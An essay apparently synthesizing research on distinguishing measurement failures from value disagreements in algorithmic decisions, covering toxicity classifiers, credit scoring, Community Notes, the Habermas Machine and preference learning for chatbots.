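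Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is free of live virus than a vet inoculating a monkey does, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both, but both can use the same probability.

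Applied to a website that moderates comments, Jeffrey's proposal works as follows. Let p be the probability that a comment is toxic, L the harm done by leaving up a toxic comment, and R the harm done by removing a harmless one. The expected harm is pL if the site leaves the comment up and (1 − p)R if it removes it. The site should therefore remove the comment when

p > R / (R + L)

The removal threshold is 80% if wrongful removal is four times as bad as leaving up a toxic comment, and 20% if it is a quarter as bad. A forum for political debate and a forum for children could use the same classifier with different thresholds, and only the thresholds would depend on their values. Perspective API worked much like this.

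Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who announces that the probability is 80% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 80%, and must again decide whether the evidence for this is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal to it.

In practice, scientists have to make decisions about error long before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists judged the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry paid for the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists could not agree and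 settled each slide by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

Counting every borderline growth as cancer overstates the danger of dioxin and leads to unnecessary costs for industry, while counting none understates the danger and puts the public at risk. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because most of the borderline growths were on slides from the two highest doses, which also showed other liver damage that an expert would recognise.

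Developers of toxicity classifiers face the same problem when they label a disputed comment by majority vote. The classifier's probabilities then depend on how raters treated borderline comments, and a website cannot undo this by changing its threshold. Jeffrey's proposal therefore keeps some, but not all, value judgements out of the measure.

Many philosophers now accept at least part of this argument. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes that the ideal of value-free science seems to have lost ground since 2000. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the argument to AI, using a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes. Governments may miss chances to improve their policies if we wrongly conclude from the low scores that lives are hard to predict, and may rely on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to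 help if we wrongly conclude the opposite. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that when AI is regulated, someone other than the developer should set the acceptable rate of failure in advance, through public deliberation, because neither training data nor a system's behaviour can show what rate is acceptable.

### Why shared values leave room for failure

People often agree about the values behind a measure, but the objection's conclusion follows only if they disagree about the values behind every measure. Someone can rely on a value that everyone involved shares and still choose a measure that serves it badly. The people who ranked patients by spending relied on the value judgement that the sickest should get help first, and the ranking was a mistake by that judgement.

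The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), shows that one can accept the premises and still keep the distinction. He held that "validity judgments are value judgments", and that adding social consequences to an account of validity only exposes values that were already there. In *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (1998), he added that testers must make such judgements throughout their work. But he also held that when low scores harm people because the test left out part of what it was meant to measure, or measured something irrelevant, the problem is one of measurement. When using valid scores does harm, he saw the problem as one of social policy.

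In one of Messick's examples, whether a low score is a measurement error depends on what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics test requires pupils to explain their answers in writing, and a pupil who calculates well but writes badly gets a low score. If the test is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, the writing is arguably irrelevant and the score is too low. But an American teachers' organisation set standards for a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes communicating mathematical ideas. By that definition, the low score may be correct. Parents and teachers may disagree about which construct the school should test, at least partly because their values differ. Once they have chosen one, whether the test measures it is mainly a question of fact.

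An investigator can judge a measure by a standard without endorsing the standard. Alexandrova and Fabian discuss a distinction by the philosopher Ernest Nagel between characterising and appraising. A vet characterises an animal when she reports that it meets the agreed definition of anaemia, and appraises it when she says that its condition is bad. Nagel hoped that characterising would keep values out of science. Alexandrova and Fabian object that researchers who treat "wellbeing" as a technical term avoid responsibility for how governments will use it. This is a good objection to publishing a wellbeing score as though its definition were neutral, but a weaker one to using Nagel's distinction in a diagnosis, where an investigator can name the definition and report only whether the measure fits it.

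The perfect-measurement question also works when people define a construct differently, because we can imagine having a perfect measure for each definition. If the parents and teachers knew every pupil's exact mathematical knowledge and exact mathematical power, any remaining argument over which to report would be about values.

Whether a measure fails therefore depends on the parties judging it and the stated goal. It fails for those parties if they all accept the goal and, judging by that goal alone, would all replace the measure with another available one. Judging by the goal alone rules out self-interest. An applicant whose score rises when she saves her résumé as a PDF may want the employer to keep the software, but she cannot defend it as a way of finding outgoing staff.

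Under this definition, people can disagree about how much error to accept and still agree that a measure has failed. Douglas notes that changing the standard of evidence in a given test only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a more accurate test can reduce both. In the invented example below, a site compares three ways of moderating the same comments. Ann thinks a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed toxic comment, and Ben thinks the reverse. Each person's total counts the kind of error they consider worse three times and the other kind once.

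| System | Wrongful removals | Missed toxic comments | Harm by Ann's weights | Harm by Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 30 | 40 | 130 | 150 |
| Existing classifier, higher threshold | 10 | 60 | 90 | 190 |
| New classifier | 20 | 25 | 85 | 95 |

Ann would raise the existing classifier's threshold and Ben would not, so their dispute about the threshold is a value disagreement. Both prefer the new classifier to the existing one at either threshold. If they count errors by the same definition of toxicity, they can agree that the existing classifier has failed without agreeing on how much weight to give each kind of error. Without the new classifier, only the dispute about the threshold would remain.

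### Who counts as a party

A critic can accept all this and still ask who chose Ann and Ben, because a diagnosis that holds only for a particular set of parties may change when someone else joins them.

Suppose a site's owner and advertisers agree that a toxic comment is one that would offend the average user, and the site's classifier predicts this accurately. Speakers of a minority dialect, whose jokes the site removes, say a comment is toxic only if it offends the people it is addressed to. Whether there is a measurement failure depends on whose views count, even if the comments, the classifier and the figures stay the same. If only the owner and advertisers count, nothing has failed. If the speakers count as well, there is a value disagreement about whose reactions matter. If only the speakers count, there is a measurement failure, because the classifier is a bad measure of whether comments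 offend the people they are addressed to.

No test of the data can show which set of parties is the right one. Alexandrova and Fabian count as stakeholders everyone whom a project could foreseeably help or harm, including the researchers, and want them to share power over the measure. Ohnesorge contrasts their approach, which gives special weight to the people who use a measure or are subject to it, with that of the philosopher Andrew Schroeder, who would rely on the values of the democratic public. Schroeder worries that people will lose trust in science if scientists adapt their measures to particular groups. On the site in the example, Schroeder's approach would probably favour the average user's standard, while Alexandrova and Fabian's would give the dialect speakers more say.

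Alexandrova and Fabian tried their approach with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship and wanted to measure whether its clients were "thriving". They began with a survey of the charity's users, which drew 1,550 responses. A working group of clients, staff and academics then interviewed one another and drafted a theory of thriving. Twelve more people who had experienced hardship suggested changes, mostly to the wording, and the charity's users were asked to endorse the result in a second survey. The project shows that people without technical training can help define a construct. But when Alexandrova and Fabian described the project, it had not yet produced a fully tested scale, and they warn that an organisation can use such exercises as public relations.

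The critic is therefore right that a diagnosis includes at least one value judgement, about whose goals count, but this does not make the diagnosis arbitrary. Some failures, such as a personality score that depends on the file format, are failures under any reasonable choice of whose goals count. In other cases, investigators can publish two diagnoses, one for the owner and its customers and one for everyone the system affects. If the two differ, readers will know that leaving people out changed the result.

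### What earthquake scales suggest

Even if everyone agrees on who the stakeholders are, it may be impossible to build a good measure around their values. Ohnesorge argues that philosophers who want to fit measures to stakeholders' values have assumed, without evidence, that a concept can be successfully quantified in many ways, one for each group. The history of earthquake scales suggests that this assumption is wrong.

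Early earthquake scales measured intensity, meaning an earthquake's effects at a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with signs ranging from instrument readings to "general panic". Residents sent in reports of what they had felt and seen, and the resulting maps showed where the ground had shaken most, which helped planners decide where to restrict building. However, intensity was not a quantity in Ohnesorge's sense, which requires that differences between values be comparable. Nobody could say whether the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from V to VII. Different signs could also indicate different levels, so the same earthquake could have two intensities in the same town.

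In 1935 the seismologist Charles Richter published a scale that gives each earthquake a single magnitude:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀)

Here A is the largest wave on an instrument's recording, and A₀ is the wave that a standard small earthquake would produce at the same distance. Each step of one in magnitude means a tenfold increase in the size of the wave, so a wave 1,000 times as large as the standard one gives a magnitude of 3, and one 10,000 times as large gives 4. A later scale measures an earthquake's "moment", the area of the fault that slipped multiplied by the distance it moved and the stiffness of the rock. The moment approximates the energy released and is consistent across regions and instruments.

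Seismologists succeeded by changing what "earthquake size" meant, from effects on the ground to the event at its source. The new numbers were of little use to residents who wanted to know which districts were dangerous. In this century seismologists have had to revive intensity scales based on people's reports to make progress in reducing risk. Ohnesorge concludes that scientists often face a choice between a successful quantity and one that serves stakeholders' values, and that political legitimacy must come from elsewhere. He suggests that researchers might have freedom in designing a scale as long as it serves stakeholders in the medium or long term, but does not work out how to ensure this.

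One case is not enough to support Ohnesorge's claim that the conflict is frequent. Seismologists could also keep both scales once they saw that each measured something different. Magnitude is an excellent measure of the energy an earthquake releases but a poor guide to which houses will collapse. A city that used it to decide which houses to reinforce would have a measurement failure, even though the scale is sound.

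The argument partly applies to hiring. An employer that wants to interview the best 20 of 200 applicants only needs to rank them correctly, so the steps between scores don't have to be equal. But employers do face pressure to replace what people care about with something easier to measure. Alexandrova and Fabian report that developers of health questionnaires sometimes drop a question because its answers have the wrong statistical properties, even though it asks about an ability that patients consider crucial. An employer that replaces supervisors' ratings with the number of insurance claims processed may likewise get a more consistent measure but stop noticing who helps their colleagues.

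The argument carries over less well to toxicity, because comments have no equivalent of the energy released by an earthquake. If toxicity depends on how people react, a measure that ignores their reactions measures something else. The share of a group that objects to a comment is already a number with equal steps, since going from 20% to 30% adds as many people as going from 60% to 70%. Researchers can calculate this share separately for dialect speakers and for the average user, and check both figures by asking again. Ohnesorge might answer that this only counts opinions and does not measure a property of the comment. That count may be enough for a website deciding whether to remove a comment, although the website still has to decide whose objections to count.

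## Remedies for each cause, and what happens when they are swapped

In 1959 the sociologist James Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden argued that how an organisation makes a decision should depend on what its members disagree about. Their essay, *Strategies, Structures, and Processes of Organizational Decision*, sorts disputes by whether members want the same outcomes and whether they agree on what would produce them.

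| | Members agree on what causes what | Members disagree on what causes what |
|---|---|---|
| They want the same outcomes | Computation: specialists work out the answer | Judgement: experts weigh the evidence and the majority view prevails |
| They want different outcomes | Compromise: representatives of each side bargain | Inspiration: someone offers a new vision that both sides will follow |

If a city and its residents both want fewer injuries but disagree about which roads are dangerous, engineers should judge. If they accept the same injury figures and still want different roads repaired, the engineers have no special authority and the two sides have to bargain.

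The scheme sorts disputes by what people believe, so it doesn't catch cases where they agree on something false. Before 2019, for example, hospitals and software developers agreed that spending was a good guide to sickness. Under Thompson and Tuden's table, they should have computed, and they did. Someone has to check the facts before agreement about them is a reason to compute.

### Repairing a measure

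When the parties want the same outcome, the quickest repair is often to retrain the model on a better label, as the hospital algorithm's developer did in its test with the researchers. This works only if someone has recorded a better label.

A validation study tests the measure itself. Investigators draw a random sample of cases, measure the construct in each as carefully as they can, and compare the results with the system's scores. A city could send engineers to inspect 100 roads without telling them the system's rankings. If the inspection results had a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.34 and 0.63. With 1,000 roads, the range would be 0.45 to 0.55. Investigators need a large sample from each group they want to compare, and they have to repeat the study when the model or the population changes.

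Sometimes the label is sound but the model has too little information about some people. The remedy is then to collect more data, but this may help little, as when bank records barely improved the accuracy of credit scores. People also give up some privacy before anyone knows whether the data will help.

If no measure passes a validation study, an organisation can decline to automate the decision. For example, an employer that cannot find a valid personality test could stop scoring personality. But human interviewers may do no better, since unstructured interviews predict job performance about as weakly as tests of conscientiousness do. The employer should compare the score with whatever would replace it, such as a structured interview or a lottery among qualified applicants.

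### Random approval

Random approval is a remedy for selective labels, the lack of outcome data for people the system rejected. For example, a lender accepts a small random share of the applicants just below its cut-off and records whether they repay.

In an invented example, a lender rejects 10,000 people a year whose scores fall just short. Half have thin credit files and half have thick ones. The lender now approves 200 people from each half at random, and 20 of those with thin files and 40 of those with thick files default. The score had rated the two groups as equally risky, but the thick-file group defaulted twice as often, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Each borrower represents 25 applicants, so the lender can estimate that about 4,500 of the 5,000 people with thin files would have repaid.

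If the lender loses $4,000 on each default and earns $600 on each repaid loan, it breaks even when 13% of borrowers default. The 60 defaults cost it $240,000 and the 340 repaid loans earn $204,000, so the trial costs $36,000. The lender learns that it could probably lend to people with thin files at a profit. It cannot yet be sure, because with only 200 such borrowers, their true default rate could be from about 6% to 14%.

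Limiting the trial to borderline cases keeps the cost down but provides no data on people far below the cut-off. The borrowers also bear some of the risk. Nobody should run such a trial where a single mistake could kill someone, for example by sending home patients whom a model classifies as too ill to leave hospital.

### Deciding between people who want different things

Better data cannot settle a value disagreement, so the parties need a procedure that the losers will also accept. Voting and legislation are the most familiar procedures. For instance, a legislature could decide how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow an approval gap, a question that Upstart and its monitor could not settle. But an ordinary vote ignores how much each person cares, so 60 people who gain a little can outvote 40 who lose a great deal. Rules can also change with the government, as lenders found when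 the federal credit regulator abandoned disparate impact in 2026.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and other researchers introduced in 2022, makes the choice of voters explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six speakers of a dialect and six other people. The software draws matching raters from its data, combines their predicted verdicts, and repeats this with many juries. Suppose 10% of the dialect's speakers and 70% of other raters would call a comment toxic. If speakers make up a tenth of the raters, 64% of the whole pool would call it toxic, and a majority vote would remove it. On the evenly split jury, only 40% would call it toxic, so a majority vote would keep it.

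When the researchers asked people with experience of moderation to choose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The method's main weakness is that a model predicts the jurors' views on a new comment, and nobody asks the jurors themselves. If few dialect speakers rated comments in the first place, the model may predict their views badly. The method also requires someone to choose the jury.

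People who want different things do not always need a common rule. A platform can let each country, community or user choose how strictly to filter comments. Americans were much more divided than the French over acting against the same hateful post, so separate settings would satisfy more people than one rule. Separate settings work badly when one person's choice affects another. A woman can hide threats from her own feed, but this does not protect her if the people making them can still organise. Separate settings also cannot resolve a disagreement over a loan, because a lender cannot give the same applicant two decisions.

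Appeals let people harmed by a decision ask for a review. They correct individual errors well, and a company that records why each appeal succeeded or failed also learns about causes. If reviewers keep finding that the classifier misread comments, the measure is at fault, but if they find that it applied the rule correctly and users still object, the users probably disagree with the rule. However, people can appeal only decisions they know about, and a patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over would not have known there was anything to appeal.

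### Deliberation and the Habermas Machine

Deliberation asks people to exchange reasons before they decide, in the hope that some will change their minds or find an option that none had considered. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the example of the American system for allocating donor kidneys. An earlier rule was based on how long patients had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and whether it gave enough weight to urgency. The process of replacing it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and led to a new algorithm that weighed ten variables and was widely praised by doctors and patient groups.

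Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to make deliberation faster with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice voting method uses these predictions to select the statements that the members see. The members rank these statements and criticise the winning one, and the system produces revised versions for a final vote.

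Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is only a modest lead. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the main results held in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. The system's practical advantage is speed, since it writes statements in seconds and could in principle handle far more opinions than a person could read.

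It is unknown whether it would work at that scale, because the groups had no more than five members. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for endorsement might give a large group short, bland statements with little content. Members would then agree only in words. Organisers could check for this by asking members to apply the statement to specific cases. If everyone endorses "protect users from abuse" but they split over which of ten comments to remove, the statement has not resolved their disagreement.

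The result also depends on how well the model predicts each person's ranking, and language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. A system meant to settle a value disagreement can therefore have a measurement failure itself. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

Other critics object to the aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and keeps people apart, since they write and vote in private and never speak to one another. Volpe, whose argument appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), points out that Habermas did not say deliberation should aim at consensus. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the system partly because they misunderstood its design, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in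 Science (2025)*. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back.

### Community Notes

X's Community Notes uses agreement between opponents as a filter. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. Until February 2022 the platform, then called Twitter, showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large group with one political view could get its notes shown without anyone else's support. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced this one. It predicts each rating as

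r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful and iᵤ is the rater's own leniency. The algorithm infers the viewpoints of the rater, fᵤ, and of the note, fₙ, from past ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the rest, and the note appears if iₙ is at least 0.40.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.3. All of the 90 find note A helpful, and none of the 10 do. Note B gets helpful ratings from 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. The old rule would show A, which has 90% support, but not B, which has 80%. Under the new rule, A has a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, because viewpoint explains the whole split. B's ratings do not depend on viewpoint, so its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and only B appears. This example omits the real algorithm's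 penalty on large values.

The rule seems to reduce partisanship among the volunteers. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the change. They found that contributors split less cleanly into two camps afterward, although the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the sample of 160 notes was too small to rule out chance. Other changes on the platform may also have contributed.

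Notes slow the spread of posts, but they usually arrive late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note cut subsequent reposts by 46.1%. Over a post's whole life the reduction was 11.6%, because about three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. Earlier estimates conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement.

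The main weakness is that most notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes from 2022 to 2024. X displayed 10% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, often after people who usually disagreed with a note's author saw the note and rated it down. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. Mündges calculates that Meta's version has one published note for about every 28 contributors.

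A small group of raters can also have a large influence on which notes appear. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were more partisan than the rest. When the researchers reran X's published algorithm without some of these raters, different notes appeared, and the outcome often depended on a few dozen users.

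### When developers treat disagreement as noise

Chatbot developers often show raters two answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The standard method assumes that all raters share one scale of values and sometimes make random errors. If the raters want different things, the developers have mistaken a value disagreement for random error.

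Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The invented figures below extend the example to three answers and 100 raters, 60 with high incomes and 40 with low incomes.

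| Answer | Value to each high-income rater | Value to each low-income rater | Average value | Comparisons won | Comparisons won if nobody sees "grants only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice only | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| Essay advice and grants | 9 | 50 | 25.4 | 70% | 40% |
| Grants only | 0 | 40 | 16 | 20% | – |

With all three answers in the data, the combined answer wins. If "grants only", which is nobody's favourite, is left out, essay advice wins, although it is worth much less on average than the combined answer. So what the chatbot tells students about grants depends on which other answers the developers included. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 high-income raters pretended to like the combined answer least, its share would fall from 70% to 40% and their own favourite would win.

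More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average values. They also proved that the standard method usually ranks answers correctly by average value when the differences between raters are random noise of the same kind for every answer. The standard method is therefore a sound remedy for inconsistency, but it can go badly wrong when developers apply it to a value disagreement.

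To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They then calculate

r² = V / (V + W)

where V is how much the average score varies between answers and W is the typical spread of scores for a single answer. A low r² means that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, has a large effect. With the values in the table, V is about 63 and W about 270, so r² is 0.19. In practice the model has to estimate these values from comparisons.

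The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. For one version of their model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness ratings alone, and 0.53 when they combined the two without saying which was which. They also made another version more cautious by judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the standard model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the cautious version preferred it 13% of the time.

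Developers cannot identify the cause from a low r² alone, because carelessness and disagreement among raters both widen the range of scores. They would still need a repeat-rating test to tell the two apart. Carelessness calls for clearer instructions or more ratings, but if the raters want different things, someone has to decide whose preferences should count.

### Consultation over a faulty measure

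The opposite mistake is to negotiate when the parties already agree. Suppose a hospital has 100 places in a care programme, and a score trained on spending gives 85 to group A and 15 to group B. Both groups want the sickest patients to go first, and an accurate measure of illness would have given 70 places to group A and 30 to group B. Managers mistake the resulting complaints for a conflict of interest and invite patients from both groups to negotiate, and they settle on 78 and 22. The compromise leaves eight very sick people in group B without a place, and the hospital still uses spending to choose patients within each group. The split is also harder to challenge later because patients agreed to it.

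Community Notes carries a similar risk when a post makes a factual claim. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, one commentator wrote on X that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Neither state has such a rule, as anyone can check by reading the law. But X shows a correction only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. The news-rating company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it identified on X had no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

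That figure does not show how many notes failed for lack of agreement, because volunteers may never have written notes for some posts. Other evidence suggests that agreement depends on the subject. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win support from both sides, while *Community Notes* (2025) warns that the rule may neglect claims that people can verify but still argue about.

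Many people do not believe professional fact-checkers. Nudo and colleagues cite research in which people across the political spectrum found community notes more trustworthy than fact-checkers' labels. A platform could have fact-checkers decide whether a claim is false and have raters with different views choose the wording of the correction.

### Who gains from the wrong diagnosis

A company that describes a value disagreement as a measurement problem keeps the decision with its own engineers and can answer critics by promising better data. If its product doesn't measure what the company claims, it can call the failure a value disagreement and say that reasonable people differ, which sounds better than admitting the failure and may be safer in court.

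Meta's decision to end professional fact-checking in the United States shows how a vague complaint can leave the cause unclear. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the programme had led to "too much censorship", according to The Straits Times. If he meant that fact-checkers often got the facts wrong, Meta could have audited their verdicts. If he meant that Meta was too hard on posts that were false, it could have kept the verdicts and softened the penalties. By ending the programme, Meta avoided having to say which problem it saw. It also no longer had to pay American fact-checkers, though this does not show that money was the motive.

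Consultation can serve a company's interests too. Palomo Hernández argues that publishing research on the Habermas Machine works as marketing for Google, because it makes AI look socially useful and may weaken demands for regulation. That motive is hard to prove, and the experiment's results do not depend on it. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, which are hard for participants to challenge.

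One safeguard is to make an organisation commit to specifics before it applies a remedy. If it blames its data, it can state which data it will collect, by what date, and how much of the gap it expects to close. If the gap remains on that date, the people affected have good grounds to demand a say in setting the goal. If the organisation wants a consultation instead, it can first publish a validation study of its measure, then let participants reject the measure as well as choose between policies.

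### Three warning signs for chatbots

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also match remedies to causes, but for individual requests to a language model. They describe three signals that an ordinary single answer is inadequate.

| Signal | How to detect it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Structural conflict: goals such as helpfulness and safety clash | Separate scores for each goal point in different directions | Keep the scores separate and set limits that no other benefit can outweigh |
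| Normative disagreement: people with a legitimate stake judge the same answer differently | Groups of raters disagree with one another | Present several views, adapt to the context, or let those affected decide |
| Epistemic ambiguity: the model lacks facts it needs | The request has several possible meanings or omits something important | Ask a question, decline to answer, or pass the request to a person |

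When several signals occur together, Bao and colleagues apply the remedies in order. In their example, a hospital's compliance officer wants a quick briefing for the board about a contractor who may have leaked a spreadsheet. The model should first respect privacy and the law, then ask whether the officer has authority and what has leaked. Next it should consider how the interests of patients, the contractor and the board differ. It should draft the briefing only after these steps, and leave out personal details.

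Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented prompts. By their criteria, 13.7% of the 364 responses succeeded, or 27.2% including partial successes. The test is small, and they present it only to show that a response can look acceptable when the model has missed the problem.

Like LaCroix's three axes, these signals do not correspond exactly to value disagreement and measurement failure. A structural conflict can arise within one person who wants an answer to be both useful and safe. Setting firm limits first also requires someone to decide which limits are firm, and people may disagree about that.

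The signals can also point to the wrong remedy. If one group of raters misreads a dialect, the groups will disagree, and a model that presents both views will preserve the mistake. A bad proxy may produce no signal, as with the hospital algorithm, which had one clear goal and detailed insurance records.
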